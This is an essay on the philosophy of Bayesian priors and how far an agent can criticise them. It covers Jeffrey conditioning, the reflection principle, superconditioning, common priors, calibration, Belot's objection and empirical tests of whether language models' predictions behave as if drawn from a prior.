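Hanson, subjective Bayesians and objective Bayesians disagree about which priors are acceptable, but they all assume that an agent has one. This assumption comes from the view that a rational agent changes its beliefs only by becoming certain of some proposition and conditioning on it. On that view, an agent's current probabilities are its first probabilities conditioned on everything it has learned since, so they can be calculated without reference to the belief states in between.

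The philosopher Richard Jeffrey held that an agent can move rationally from one belief state to the next without becoming certain of anything, a position he called radical probabilism. On this view, each state is prior to the ones after it, but none has to be the state from which all the others follow.

### A colour in dim light

Suppose you are in a dim storeroom, looking for a chair from your grandmother's set. You know the chair in front of you is either green or blue, and before you look at it you give green a probability of 0.3. You think a green chair has a 0.9 chance of belonging to the set and a blue one a 0.2 chance, so your probability that this chair belongs is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41. Then you glance at it. It looks green, but in the dim light you end up only 0.8 confident that it is.

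You can't condition on "the chair is green", because that would make you certain of it. Jeffrey's rule, which philosophers call Jeffrey conditioning, takes your new probabilities for the colours as given and keeps your old probabilities given each colour:

$$P'(\text{set}) = P'(\text{green})\,P(\text{set} \mid \text{green}) + P'(\text{blue})\,P(\text{set} \mid \text{blue})$$

Your new probability that the chair belongs to the set is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76.

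| | Before the glance | After the glance |
|---|---|---|
| Green, from the set | 0.27 | 0.72 |
| Green, not from the set | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Blue, from the set | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Blue, not from the set | 0.56 | 0.16 |

Ordinary conditioning is the special case in which the glance leaves you certain of the colour. If you were certain it was green, your probability would be 0.9.

Jeffrey's rule doesn't explain where the 0.8 came from. In *Superconditioning*, Huttegger (2024) uses Brian Skyrms's term "black box learning" for cases like this, in which something changes the agent's probabilities but the agent has no proposition that describes what it learned.

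One could object that you did become certain of how the chair looked to you, but it is hard to state what you became certain of. "It looked greenish" is too vague, because you might say the same about a glance that left you at 0.6, and nobody knows exactly what light reached their eyes. David Lewis thought that his own advice to condition was for an idealised agent that never mistakes its evidence, and that Jeffrey's was for a fallible one. If that is right, a single prior that accounts for all of an agent's later beliefs is also part of the idealisation.

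Jeffrey conditioning also makes order matter. Suppose a second glance moves your probability for green from 0.8 to 0.4. If the same two numbers had come in the opposite order, you would have ended at 0.8. Defenders of the rule answer that 0.8 and 0.4 are the effects of the glances, and that the same glances in a different order would have had different effects. Recording how much each glance multiplied your odds removes the dependence on order. The first glance raised them from 3:7 to 4:1, a factor of 28/3, and the second lowered them to 2:3, a factor of 1/6. Applying these factors in either order gives 2:3. The glances then behave like ordinary evidence, although you still have no propositions to condition on.

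Like ordinary conditioning, the rule still leaves your probabilities *given* each colour unchanged. Radical probabilism doesn't require even this. On seeing the chair, you might also change your mind about how likely a green chair is to come from the set. *Fine-Grained Evidence* (Yablo 2026) argues for changes of this type when learning that something is true also changes your view about what makes it true. For example, the way you find out that somebody moved the chair might make you suspect your brother in particular. A traditional Bayesian would say that you learned more than "somebody moved the chair" and should condition on all of it. That works whenever you can say what else you learned, but you may not be able to, as with the glance.

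### Expecting your own later beliefs

If an agent can change its probabilities without citing evidence, it is unclear what would make any change irrational. The usual answer is the reflection principle, which Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984. It requires an agent to treat its later self as an expert. If *P*₀ gives your probabilities now and *P*₁ gives your probabilities later, then for any claim *A* and any number *r*,

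$$P_0(A \mid P_1(A) = r) = r$$

It follows that your present probability is an average of the probabilities you might hold later, weighted by how likely you think you are to hold each one. Before you looked at the chair, you might have thought there was a 1/3 chance that the glance would leave you at 0.8 for green and a 2/3 chance that it would leave you at 0.05. The weighted average is 0.3, which is where you began. The principle suits Jeffrey's view well because it limits what you can expect of your later beliefs but puts no restriction on what causes them to change.

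Van Fraassen defended the principle with a Dutch strategy. Suppose you think there is an even chance that you will give *A* a probability of 0.8 tomorrow, but you now think *A* is only 0.5 likely to be true if you do. You sell a bookmaker a ticket for 50 cents that pays $1 if *A* is true, and you both agree to cancel the sale if you don't reach 0.8. The bookmaker also bets you 15 cents at even odds that you won't reach it. If you don't, you lose the 15 cents. If you do, you win 15 cents, but you then think the ticket is worth 80 cents and buy it back at that price, losing 30 cents on the ticket, so you also lose 15 cents overall.

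But there are many cases in which nobody should obey the principle. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, collects six types.

In one counterexample to Reflection, you are about to take LSQ, a drug that makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Reflection would require you to be 99% confident now that you can fly this way. In another, you are eating spaghetti and know that by some later date you will have forgotten this meal and will know only that you eat spaghetti one night in ten. Reflection would require you to assign a probability of 0.1 now to the claim that there is spaghetti in front of you.

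In a third case, monks toss a fair coin to decide whether to take you to Shangri-La by the mountains or by the sea. If you go by sea, they will replace your memories of the journey with memories of the mountains. The coin sends you by the mountains, so they leave your memories alone. While you are walking there, you are certain that you are taking the mountain route. But when you arrive, you can't tell whether your memories are real, so you give the mountain route a probability of 1/2.

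Briggs's own example is the most awkward for a radical probabilist. You are an agnostic considering enrolling at a university where all the professors believe that people may choose what to believe. You expect that a few years there would make you a theist. Only your standards for belief would change, without any drug or memory loss, but your enrolment is still no evidence that God exists. If any change of mind can be rational, it is hard to say why you shouldn't defer to this one.

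One response keeps the principle for agents who trust themselves. Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock describe a "Rational Joe", who sometimes misjudges his evidence but expects to overestimate it as much as he underestimates it. His expected later belief is therefore the right one for him to hold now. Briggs objects that agents without Joe's virtues shouldn't imitate him. Briggs's qualified principle says that an agent should obey reflection only if it is certain that it will condition on true evidence. An agent that is nearly certain of this should come close to obeying reflection.

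That qualification handles all six types of case, but Jeffrey can't simply adopt it, because it uses conditioning to decide which later beliefs deserve the agent's trust, and he wanted to stop requiring conditioning. He needs a way to distinguish learning from being drugged without assuming that the agent conditions on anything.

### When a change of belief fits some prior

The statisticians Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell (1982) proved a result about when we can represent a change of belief as conditioning in a larger space of possibilities than the agent's own. Conditioning in this larger space is called superconditioning. The agent need not be aware of the propositions that the larger space adds.

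Suppose an agent moves from probabilities *P* to probabilities *P′*. Diaconis and Zabell showed that some larger space represents the move as conditioning if and only if there is a number *B* such that, for every possibility *ω*,

$$P'(\omega) \le B \cdot P(\omega)$$

With finitely many possibilities, this means only that the agent never gives a positive probability to something that it had given zero.

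The glance at the chair easily meets this condition. We can add an imaginary signal that always occurs if the chair is green and occurs with probability 3/28 if it is blue. The signal's probability is 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/28 = 0.375. Conditioning on it raises the probability of green from 0.3 to 0.3/0.375 = 0.8 and, like Jeffrey's rule, doesn't change the probabilities conditional on each colour. The calculation doesn't require that you noticed such a signal or that one occurred.

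The drug passes too, because if it raises your probability that you can fly from one in a billion to 0.99, you could get the same change by conditioning on a signal that is certain to occur if you can fly and has about a 1 in 100 billion chance of occurring if you can't. The same construction works for each change in a person's beliefs, with a new signal every time. So any finite history of beliefs, however strange, matches the history of an agent that conditions on a prior, as long as no probability ever rises from zero. Observing what someone comes to believe can therefore almost never show whether they have a prior and condition on it.

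Huttegger gets a more useful test by considering all the belief states that the agent might have moved to. He proves that a larger space can represent the moves from a prior *P* to the possible posteriors *P*₁, …, *Pₙ*, with exactly one of the added propositions true in each case, if and only if the prior is a weighted average of the posteriors:

$$P(\omega) = \sum_i B_i\,P_i(\omega)$$

The weights *Bᵢ* can't be negative and must sum to 1. In the larger space, they are the probabilities of the propositions the agent conditions on.

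Suppose an agent gives *A* a probability of 0.5 and will move to either 0.8 or 0.3. The weights on these two outcomes must be 0.4 and 0.6, since 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.5. These weights determine all the probabilities on the larger space.

| | *A* is true | *A* is false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First signal (agent moves to 0.8) | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Second signal (agent moves to 0.3) | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
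| Total | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Now suppose the agent will move from 0.5 to either 0.8 or 0.6. Every weighted average of 0.8 and 0.6 is at least 0.6, so conditioning a prior on evidence could not produce this pair of moves. The agent will become more confident of *A* whatever happens, so it should have been more confident already. But each move on its own is consistent with conditioning. Someone who sees the agent go from 0.5 to 0.8 can't tell whether it is conditioning without knowing where else it could have gone.

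This condition resembles the reflection principle but is weaker. The agent doesn't need opinions about its future probabilities, so the weights needn't be anything it believes. Huttegger argues that rational learning has to meet the condition, because otherwise no evidence could explain the change in probabilities, even in principle. He applies this to a robot described by Skyrms, whose engineer sees its probabilities shift but can't identify a proposition that matches the shift. Skyrms suggested that the robot might really be conditioning in its machine language, and the theorem shows when that is possible.

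The construction assumes that the possible pieces of evidence don't overlap, but some philosophers think that real evidence can. If you look at a clock with no minute marks when it is 17 minutes past the hour, perhaps all you learn is that it is between 16 and 18 minutes past. If you had looked a minute later, you would have learned that it was between 17 and 19. Huttegger replies that agents who condition on overlapping evidence are open to Dutch strategies, and that such cases may not be proper learning, but he doesn't think this settles the matter.

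Meeting the condition doesn't make a change rational either. Huttegger gives the example of two possible belief states, in each of which the agent is 90% confident that it is in the other. Something is clearly wrong with both, yet an agent that starts with even odds between them meets the condition.

Suppose the coin robot's programmer starts it at 0.5 for heads on coin A, then tosses coin B and changes the 0.5 to 0.6 if B lands heads or 0.4 if it lands tails. The prior is the equally weighted average of the two posteriors, so a larger space exists. In that space, how B lands is evidence about A, but in reality it isn't. Hanson's pre-prior is a larger space of this sort, but the agent must believe what it implies, and a robot that knows about coin B doesn't.

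### Two agents and a shared prior

Huttegger uses the same mathematics to prove that two agents could have started from one prior and then each conditioned on private evidence if and only if some probability distribution is a weighted average of the first agent's possible posteriors and also of the second's.

For a single claim *A*, this means the two ranges must overlap. Suppose Alice's evidence will leave her at 0.3 or 0.8, and Bob's will leave him at 0.7 or 0.9. Any number from 0.7 to 0.8 can be their shared prior. If it is 0.75, Alice's weights are 0.1 on 0.3 and 0.9 on 0.8, and Bob's are 0.75 on 0.7 and 0.25 on 0.9. But if Alice will end at 0.3 or 0.5 and Bob at 0.6 or 0.9, the ranges don't overlap, so Alice and Bob can't have a shared prior.

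As in Morris's result, agents lack a shared prior exactly when some bet would appeal to both sides. In the version by the game theorist Dov Samet, the bet must appeal to both whatever their private evidence turns out to be. In the second case, one such bet is a 55-cent ticket that pays $1 if *A* is true. Alice will think it worth at most 50 cents, so she will want to sell, and Bob will think it worth at least 60, so he will want to buy. In the first case, no ticket price will always appeal to both. A ticket that Bob always wants to buy must cost less than 70 cents, and at that price Alice will want to keep it if her evidence leads her to a probability of 0.8 for *A*.

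We can therefore infer little about two people's priors from their disagreement. If Alice is at 0.3 and Bob is at 0.9, they could have started from a shared prior of 0.75 in the first case. To find out whether they did, we would have to know what they would have believed on evidence they never received.

### If there was never a prior stage

Economists have argued over whether a shared prior of this kind means anything. In 1998 the economist Faruk Gul objected to Aumann's use of common priors because the prior stage is usually fictional. The players in a model have beliefs now, about the world and about each other's beliefs, but there may never have been a time when they all knew nothing. The prior is then the modeller's device for describing their present beliefs. Nobody can ask the players what they believed at the prior stage or offer them bets at it, so Gul saw no basis for assuming that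 their priors were the same.

Aumann replied in the same year that the assumption still has content, because it restricts what the players can believe now. Samet's test supports him, because we can tell whether there is a bet that both sides would always welcome from the players' possible informed beliefs alone, without supposing that they ever lacked information.

This defends the assumption's meaning well but gives little reason to think it true. Harsanyi's argument for common priors is about what people should believe at the stage that Gul calls fictional. If a shared prior is only a pattern in present beliefs, we need another reason to expect that pattern. The pattern may also fit more than one prior, since any value from 0.7 to 0.8 would work for Alice and Bob. And if nobody ever held the prior, no gene or programmer can have produced it. Gul's objection applies to the two astronomers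 but not to the drunk programmer's AI, whose prior somebody typed in.

Some philosophers accept that the prior was never a state of mind but still use it. On the time-slice view of rationality, which Sarah Moss developed from a proposal by Timothy Williamson, your beliefs at each moment must fit your evidence at that moment and needn't have any particular relation to your earlier beliefs. The prior measures how plausible each claim is before any investigation, and your probabilities at any moment should be the prior conditioned on what you know then.

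This view accounts for forgetting. Once you have forgotten the spaghetti, your only evidence is that you eat it one night in ten, so the rational probability is 0.1, and dropping to it from near certainty is no mistake. Huttegger shows that the view even allows you to be certain of a claim at one time and certain that it is false later, as long as the underlying prior gave both possibilities a positive probability. However, the ranges of beliefs you might have at the two times must still overlap, just as Alice's and Bob's must, so you can't be bound to favour one side of a bet today and the other side tomorrow.

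Christopher Meacham calls an underlying prior of this type an ur-prior. Philosophers have proposed several interpretations of ur-priors. The most promising is that an ur-prior describes an agent's evidential standards, meaning how strongly the agent takes any given body of evidence to support any given claim. Two detectives who read the same file and reach different conclusions have different ur-priors, even if neither had an opinion about the case before opening it.

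Treating the prior as a set of standards answers Gul's worry about a missing stage and Demski's similar worry about pre-priors. But Hanson's question remains, because you can learn that a gene or a coin toss gave you an optimistic way of reading evidence, just as you can learn that it gave you an optimistic first opinion. The AI's optimism setting is easier to understand as a standard, since it affects what the AI concludes wherever its observations are few. Ur-priors also give an odd result for Briggs's student. If her standards change at university, she has one ur-prior before and another afterwards, and the time-slice view allows both unless only one set of standards is rational.

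A radical probabilist has less use for ur-priors and can judge a sequence of beliefs by how well it predicts. Vovk (2023), in *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction*, considers two forecasters who repeatedly issue probabilities for the whole infinite future. He proves that either their forecasts converge or events discredit at least one of them, which in his approach means roughly that someone betting against that forecaster could grow rich without limit. He also strengthens the result along the lines of Jeffrey's radical probabilism. Logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims while still working out whether they are true, relies on a similar standard. Neither approach helps much with the astronomers, because a forecaster can be wrong about the size of the universe for a very long time before anyone makes money betting against that forecaster.

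### Do language models' predictions fit a prior?

Researchers have tried to find out whether language models behave as if they had a prior. A model shown a series of examples in its prompt will usually predict the next one well without further training, and several groups had suggested that it does this by something like Bayesian inference. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested this idea in a way that doesn't require knowing what the prior would be.

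The test uses data whose order doesn't matter, such as tosses of one coin. Bruno de Finetti proved that if a predictor treats the order as irrelevant, its predictions are those of a Bayesian with some prior over the coin's bias. Such a predictor must also have the martingale property. If it generates the next several tosses from its own predictions and then predicts the one after them, that prediction must on average equal the one it made before, because the generated tosses add no information about the coin. This property closely resembles the reflection principle, and a predictor that lacks it doesn't match any prior over the coin's bias.

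Falck and colleagues gave models 50 tosses of a simulated coin that landed heads 30%, 50% or 70% of the time, and had them continue the series. They compared these continuations with those of a Bayesian who started from Laplace's uniform prior. Over 25 invented tosses, most models stayed within the range of the Bayesian's own random variation, although GPT-4 often did not. Over 100, more of them drifted out of it. The models did worse on numbers scattered around a mean of −1. Given 100 of these numbers and asked for 50 more, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and GPT-3.5 deviated in other versions of the test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed when the data were short texts about 80 imaginary patients.

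Choosing a different prior for comparison would barely have changed the coin results, because after 50 tosses all reasonable priors lead to nearly the same predictions. So the failures count against priors in general. The longer runs are weaker evidence than they look, though, because a model with a small chance of going wrong at each step will probably go wrong somewhere in a long series, as the paper warns.

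*LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) treats being Bayesian as a matter of degree. It accepts that models can't be exact Bayesians, since shuffling a set of examples changes their predictions even when the order carries no information. But a model's total surprise over a whole series, measured by the number of bits needed to encode the series using its predictions, can still be close to a Bayesian's. A model might therefore have no prior in the strict sense and still predict about as well as if it had one.

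*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) uses a different test, measuring how models' confidence changes as they reason. The researchers gave models forecasting questions, disputed opinions from the forum r/ChangeMyView, and academic papers whose acceptance they had to predict. Another model read each answer and scored its confidence from 0 to 1 at the start and at the end. The researchers then fitted a line to predict the change in score from the starting score. If the slope is 0.1, for example, an answer that starts at 0.9 will on average move 0.08 further upwards than one that starts at 0.1. They found positive slopes across models, subjects and prompts, with models tending to become more confident of whatever they already leaned towards. On questions with known answers, a steeper slope went with less accurate forecasts.

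This is a fault in the models, but it doesn't show that they lack a prior. The martingale property concerns what an agent itself should expect, whereas He and colleagues measured what happened on average across many questions. A coherent forecaster who starts too cautious will also tend to move away from 0.5 as evidence comes in, and an observer could predict this even though the forecaster couldn't. Falck and colleagues avoid the problem because their models generate the later data as well as the predictions.

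Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the martingale test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, answer the same question many times in a row while seeing their own previous answers, and read the probability of each option directly from the model. In their main example, the average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. The shift was smaller when the researchers first gave the model a few of its own independent answers in the prompt. It was also smaller after they trained the model further to make its early predictions match its later ones.

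Kim and colleagues suggest that the model has a coherent "true" belief state that it can't reach immediately. They acknowledge that settling down is necessary for having a prior but doesn't prove that there is one. Their accuracy figures also make it hard to regard the settled state as the model's true belief state. On one set of common-sense questions, Llama was right 78% of the time when asked once, but only 50% of the time when it answered repeatedly and they used the beliefs it settled into, without adding any independent answers to the prompt.

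## Whether a coherent agent can find fault with its own prior

An agent with a definite prior, such as Dai's coin robot, can judge that prior only by using the beliefs it already has. A short mathematical argument suggests that a coherent agent using those beliefs will always favour the prior they came from, so it can never find fault with that prior.

### Why the robot expects its own number to do best

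The argument uses the Brier score to score probabilities. This is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. It is a penalty, so lower is better. If the optimistic robot reports 0.6 for heads, its penalty is 0.4² = 0.16 if the coin lands heads and 0.6² = 0.36 if it lands tails. The robot thinks heads is 60% likely, so it expects a penalty of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24.

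If it reported 0.5 instead, the penalty would be 0.25 either way. If it reported the pessimistic robot's 0.4, it would expect 0.28. In general, an agent that believes *p* and reports *q* expects a penalty of

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the report, and the second is zero only if the agent reports what it believes. A scoring rule is strictly proper if every coherent agent expects to do better with its own probabilities than with any others. The pessimistic robot can make the same calculation, and it will expect a loss of 0.24 from its own 0.4 and 0.28 from 0.6. Each robot expects that moving to 0.5 would increase its loss by 0.01.

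Some scoring rules work differently. If the penalty were the plain distance from the truth, the optimistic robot would expect a penalty of 0.48 from reporting 0.6 and only 0.4 from reporting 1, so it would want to exaggerate. Most people would take this as a reason to reject the rule. This means we choose our measures of accuracy partly so that coherent agents will approve of their own probabilities, and we shouldn't be too impressed when they do.

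Scoring rules can expose incoherence. The agent from the Dutch book example gives a claim probability 0.75 and its negation 0.30. Its total penalty is 0.1525 if the claim is true and 1.0525 if it is false. Changing the probabilities to 0.725 and 0.275 lowers these penalties to about 0.1513 and 1.0513. The agent does better whether or not the claim is true, so it can see its mistake without relying on its opinion of the claim. De Finetti began the study of such improvements, which exist for every incoherent set of probabilities and for no coherent one.

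### Immodesty and trust

The philosopher David Lewis discussed this kind of self-approval in *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971). An inductive method is a systematic way of getting from evidence to degrees of belief. You can use one to estimate how accurate various methods are, including itself. Lewis calls a method immodest if, by its own estimate, no rival is more accurate. He compares this to choosing a consumer magazine by reading the rankings that such magazines give one another, which requires already knowing which magazine to consult.

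Lewis concludes that immodesty is necessary for a good method but not sufficient. It is a poor reason to trust a method, and he borrows the example of a fortune-teller who looked into her crystal ball to find out whether crystal gazing is reliable, and saw the answer "Yes". Immodesty is still necessary because if you trust a method that rates another as more accurate, you should switch to the other one.

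He hoped that it might still narrow the choice, and tested it on a family of methods that Carnap had studied. Suppose things come in *k* kinds, and *sᵢ* of the *s* things observed so far were of kind *i*. The method with parameter λ gives the next thing a probability of

$$\frac{s_i + \lambda/k}{s + \lambda}$$

of being of kind *i*. A larger λ makes the method slower to learn. For a coin, λ = 2 gives Laplace's rule. Lewis proved that, on any given sample and under an accuracy measure of Carnap's, exactly one of these methods is immodest.

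This is consistent with the argument from proper scoring rules because Carnap's measure scores how well a method would do from other small samples of the same things, not how good an agent's current probabilities are. Suppose an agent follows Laplace's rule and sees 98 heads in 98 tosses. It then expects the coin to land heads nearly every time. By Lewis's formula, it will judge that someone starting on a small sample of this coin's tosses would do best with a λ of about 0.04, which would make them 98% sure of another head after seeing one.

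An agent can therefore find fault with its old prior in hindsight. The optimistic robot can do this too: if coin A lands tails, it will know that 0.4 would have scored better. But this gives neither agent a reason to change its present beliefs. The agent that saw 98 heads gives another head a probability of 99/100 and expects that number to score best.

Lewis didn't accept the method that his test selected. If the sample is empty or contains only one kind of thing, the immodest method has λ = 0, which makes you certain of a second head after seeing one. He thought we should keep the requirement of immodesty and reconsider the assumptions, such as the accuracy measure. In a later note, *Spielman and Lewis on Inductive Immodesty*, he remarks that one might have guessed all these methods would be immodest on any evidence. That guess is right if a strictly proper rule scores the agent's current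 probabilities, but then immodesty can't help anyone choose between the methods.

### Certainty about one's own track record

An agent might try to find fault with its prior by checking its predictions. The usual standard is calibration, which requires that it rain on 30% of the days for which a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that a coherent forecaster assigns probability 1 to being calibrated in the long run.

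Dawid's forecaster gives a probability of rain each day and learns the next day whether it rained. Someone picks test days by any rule that uses only what the forecaster knew beforehand, such as "days with a forecast close to 30%". Let *p_k* be the proportion of test days up to day *k* on which it rained, and let *π_k* be the average forecast for those days. If there are infinitely many test days, the forecaster must give probability 1 to the claim that *p_k* − *π_k* converges to zero, because the forecaster expects each day's error to be zero on average, whatever has happened so far, and so expects the errors to average out over time.

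The theorem has the odd consequence that a coherent forecaster can have a poor record and still find nothing to correct in its latest forecast. Suppose the forecaster names a temperature each day that it thinks the next day's maximum is equally likely to exceed or not. Even if the maximum has exceeded the named temperature on 80% of the first 1,000 days, the forecaster must still give a probability of 1/2 that the next maximum will exceed the latest named temperature. It may well have raised its numbers in response to the earlier misses, but its latest number already includes every lesson it draws from them.

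If it has rained on only 20% of the days with a 30% forecast, many people would think it sensible to treat the next 30% as 20%. Dawid pointed out that this is incoherent, because the 30% was supposed to take account of that track record already. But he also thought that nobody should give probability zero to something that could easily happen, and a coherent forecaster does this with its own long-run miscalibration, even though poor calibration is common. He concluded that a forecaster should treat its own probabilities as tentatively as the output of a statistical program, and modify or replace them if they keep failing. He admitted that this is incoherent and that nothing guarantees it will work better.

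Joseph Kadane was less troubled in a comment published with Dawid's paper. He argued that coherence is a mild requirement, since someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day can satisfy it. A forecaster with a complete prior has also already said how they would respond to every possible record, so it is unclear why any record should change their mind. But Kadane thought that nobody could write down such a prior, since doing so would require anticipating every future discovery about the weather. His first point defends the theorem, but the impossibility of writing down a complete prior suggests that real forecasters, who have only part of one, may be right to recalibrate.

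Dawid doubted that any coherent prior could be immune to miscalibration. Oakes (1985) showed that none can, by describing, for any given forecaster, weather that makes its forecasts miscalibrated. In this weather, the chance of rain is 80% whenever the forecast is 30% and 20% whenever the forecast is 80%, and every other forecast is wrong in a similar way. A forecaster that keeps saying 30% will see rain on 80% of those days, although it was certain in advance that this would not happen.

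The forecaster's certainty depends on learning the results as it goes. In *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) found that if an agent gets no such feedback and the order of the events doesn't matter, it expects to be calibrated only if it regards the events as independent. For example, an agent with Laplace's prior, which treats all biases of a coin as equally likely, will give heads a probability of 1/2 on every toss if it never sees how the coin lands. Yet it is practically certain that the long-run frequency of heads won't be exactly 1/2. The agent expects to be miscalibrated, but it can't name a better number because it doesn't know in which direction it will be off.

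### Belot's objection

Bayesians can also be certain that they will eventually find the truth, even when they face a problem designed to defeat them. Weatherson (2015), in *For Bayesians, Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision*, gives a clear version of this objection, which Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, first raised. (Orgulity is an old word for pride.)

An agent sees an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and must judge whether it is periodic, meaning that it repeats the same block forever. The agent succeeds if its probability that the sequence is periodic eventually reaches the correct side of 1/2 and stays there. Belot calls a prior open-minded if, after any finite amount of data, some continuation would put this probability at 1/2 or above and another would put it below 1/2.

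An agent could get an open-minded prior by putting half its probability on a fair coin and spreading the other half over all the periodic sequences. Suppose that, given a periodic sequence, the all-0s sequence has a probability of 1/10. A fair coin produces four 0s in a row only 1/16 of the time, so after four 0s the agent will think the sequence is probably periodic. A long enough patternless stretch will bring the probability of a periodic sequence back below 1/2, and enough repetition of any block will raise it above 1/2 again.

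Someone who chooses the digits can go on doing this forever, so the agent never settles. This can begin after any finite sequence of digits, and Belot shows that the sequences on which an open-minded agent fails are typical in a standard topological sense. Yet the agent must assign probability zero to the set of all these sequences. Belot thinks a theory of rationality shouldn't require such arrogance.

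The objection depends partly on what we mean by "typical", because an infinite set can be overwhelmingly large by topological standards and negligible by probabilistic ones, or the reverse. The agent can reply that its prior, unlike topology, measures how likely sequences are. The agent is also certain only about the infinite long run, and can be quite unsure what it will believe after a million digits. *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* argues that the worry largely disappears if we consider large but finite numbers of observations. Bayesians who don't require probabilities to add up over infinitely many possibilities can avoid the certainty.

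Weatherson thinks Belot's argument works against agents with a single prior, and he recommends having a set of priors instead. Each prior in the set is certain of its own success, but the agent can doubt that there is any time by which they will all be on the right side of 1/2. He compares the agent to a parliament, which can reasonably claim a power to make laws that no member should claim alone. The set must be chosen carefully. If it is too broad, then however long the agent sees only 0s, some prior in the set will still give "periodic" a low probability.

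Weatherson distinguishes this modesty from the kind Lewis discussed. An agent that admits it may never find the truth can still expect every other prior to do worse than its own.

### Rivals the agent can't write out

In *Reflective Bayesianism* (2021), Demski accepts that no coherent agent should prefer another prior that it has fully spelled out. If it did, it should already have switched. But an agent can believe that someone else knows more than it does without knowing what they believe, and the argument from scoring rules doesn't cover this case.

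Suppose an inspector has examined coin A and will announce a probability of either 0.9 or 0.1 for heads. The robot trusts the inspector enough to adopt whichever number it hears. To be consistent with its current probability of 0.6, it must think there is a 5/8 chance of hearing 0.9, since 5/8 × 0.9 + 3/8 × 0.1 = 0.6. It expects a penalty of 0.09 if it uses the inspector's number, compared with 0.24 if it uses its own.

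The robot therefore believes that a much better opinion than its own exists. But 0.6 is still its best guess until it hears the number and can adopt that opinion. A robot also needs some reason to think the other party knows more before it defers, which is why neither coin robot would defer to the other.

In Demski's other example, the agent can describe a rival prior exactly but hasn't worked out the probabilities it assigns. An agent can prefer a prior whose description includes running an accurate program for factoring numbers. Suppose the agent gives a probability of 0.6 to the claim that 8,633 is prime, and so expects a penalty of 0.24. A program that tries each prime up to 92 will assign the claim either 1 or 0, and the agent knows that the answer will be right, so it expects the program's penalty to be zero. When it runs the program, it finds that 8,633 is 89 × 97 and lowers its probability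 to zero without having observed anything about the world.

Strictly speaking, this agent wasn't coherent. The laws of probability require certainty about mathematical truths, so a coherent agent would have given the claim probability zero from the start. The example shows that the argument for self-approval applies only to agents that have worked out everything that follows from their beliefs, which no real agent has done.

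### Doubting one's own reasoning

A fully rational agent can also be unsure whether its probabilities are the rational ones for its evidence. In one example from philosophy, ground control tells a pilot that there is a 99% chance his air is about to lose oxygen. Low oxygen would make his degrees of belief slightly irrational without his noticing. The air stays normal and his reasoning remains perfect, but he would be overconfident if he felt sure of this.

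Such an agent should not always average the probabilities that it thinks might be rational. Suppose you glance at the clock with no minute marks, and your eyesight is such that the rational response is always to give 1/3 to the true minute and 1/3 to each of its neighbours. The clock reads 12:17, so you give 1/3 each to 12:16, 12:17 and 12:18, and you are certain that the time is within a minute of 12:17. But if it is really 12:16 or 12:18, you should have been only 2/3 confident of that claim, because you should have given 1/3 to 12:15 or 12:19. The probabilities that you think might be rational therefore average 7/9, although the rational probability is 1.

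By your own estimate, then, your certainty can't be too low and is probably too high. The average of the numbers that might be rational is (2/3 + 1 + 2/3)/3 = 7/9. You should still stay certain rather than move to 7/9, because the claim is true at all three of the times you consider possible. You expect a penalty of zero from staying certain and about 0.07 from adopting whichever number is rational.

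A better principle is to take each opinion that might be rational, update it on the information that it is the rational one, and average the results. If the rational opinion is the one for 12:16, then the time is 12:16, so the update makes the claim certain. The same holds for the other two times, so the new average is 1 and you can keep your certainty.

This doesn't excuse every agent that doubts itself. Pangloss is 99% confident that some peace talks will succeed, and he knows that he is often overconfident about good outcomes and never underconfident. He thinks the rational level of confidence is either 99% or 66%. But even if he supposes that it is 66%, he remains about 99% confident, although the supposition gives him no extra information about the talks. This is a fault, and he can find it by comparing his own beliefs.

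The drunk programmer's AI cannot find fault with itself in the way that Pangloss can, because its high expectations seem justified to it. An AI could do so only if it already thought its optimism was a bias.

An agent may also not know its exact probabilities. People can rarely say whether they are 60% or 62% confident of something, so they can't make the comparison in the scoring argument precisely. This matters little, because reporting a number that is off by 0.02 adds only 0.0004 to the expected penalty.

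### What would justify trusting a prior?

An agent can reason like a Bayesian, obeying the laws of probability and conditioning on its evidence, without believing anything that would justify this policy. Demski compares this to mathematicians who use set theory. They believe that its axioms are consistent, but they can't prove this from the axioms unless the axioms are inconsistent. *Reflective Bayesianism* lists several beliefs that would justify Bayesian reasoning.

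The simplest belief is that your own prior is best. Demski compares this to thinking that your prior gives the actual frequencies of different possible universes. The argument from scoring rules shows only that you won't prefer a rival prior you have spelled out, which isn't enough to support this belief. The argument also applies equally to both coin robots, and they can't both have the best prior.

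A more modest belief is that nobody can gain information without observing something. On this view, other people might have better priors than yours, but you couldn't get closer to theirs just by thinking. The factoring program is a counterexample, and Demski sees no way to justify the belief except for an agent with unlimited computing power.

Many theorems about Bayesian learning assume realizability, meaning that the true description of the world is among the hypotheses the agent considers. Under this assumption, once the agent becomes confident enough of the true hypothesis, which can happen quickly, it will make the best decisions available. Someone who uses Solomonoff's prior can defend realizability by arguing that everything physical is computable. Demski used to hold the broader view that anything real must have a mathematical description, but now thinks this may be true of our universe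 without being necessarily true.

Realizability is especially demanding for an agent that is part of the world it describes. As Demski notes, an agent that can use the true hypothesis must have enough computing power to simulate the whole world, including itself.

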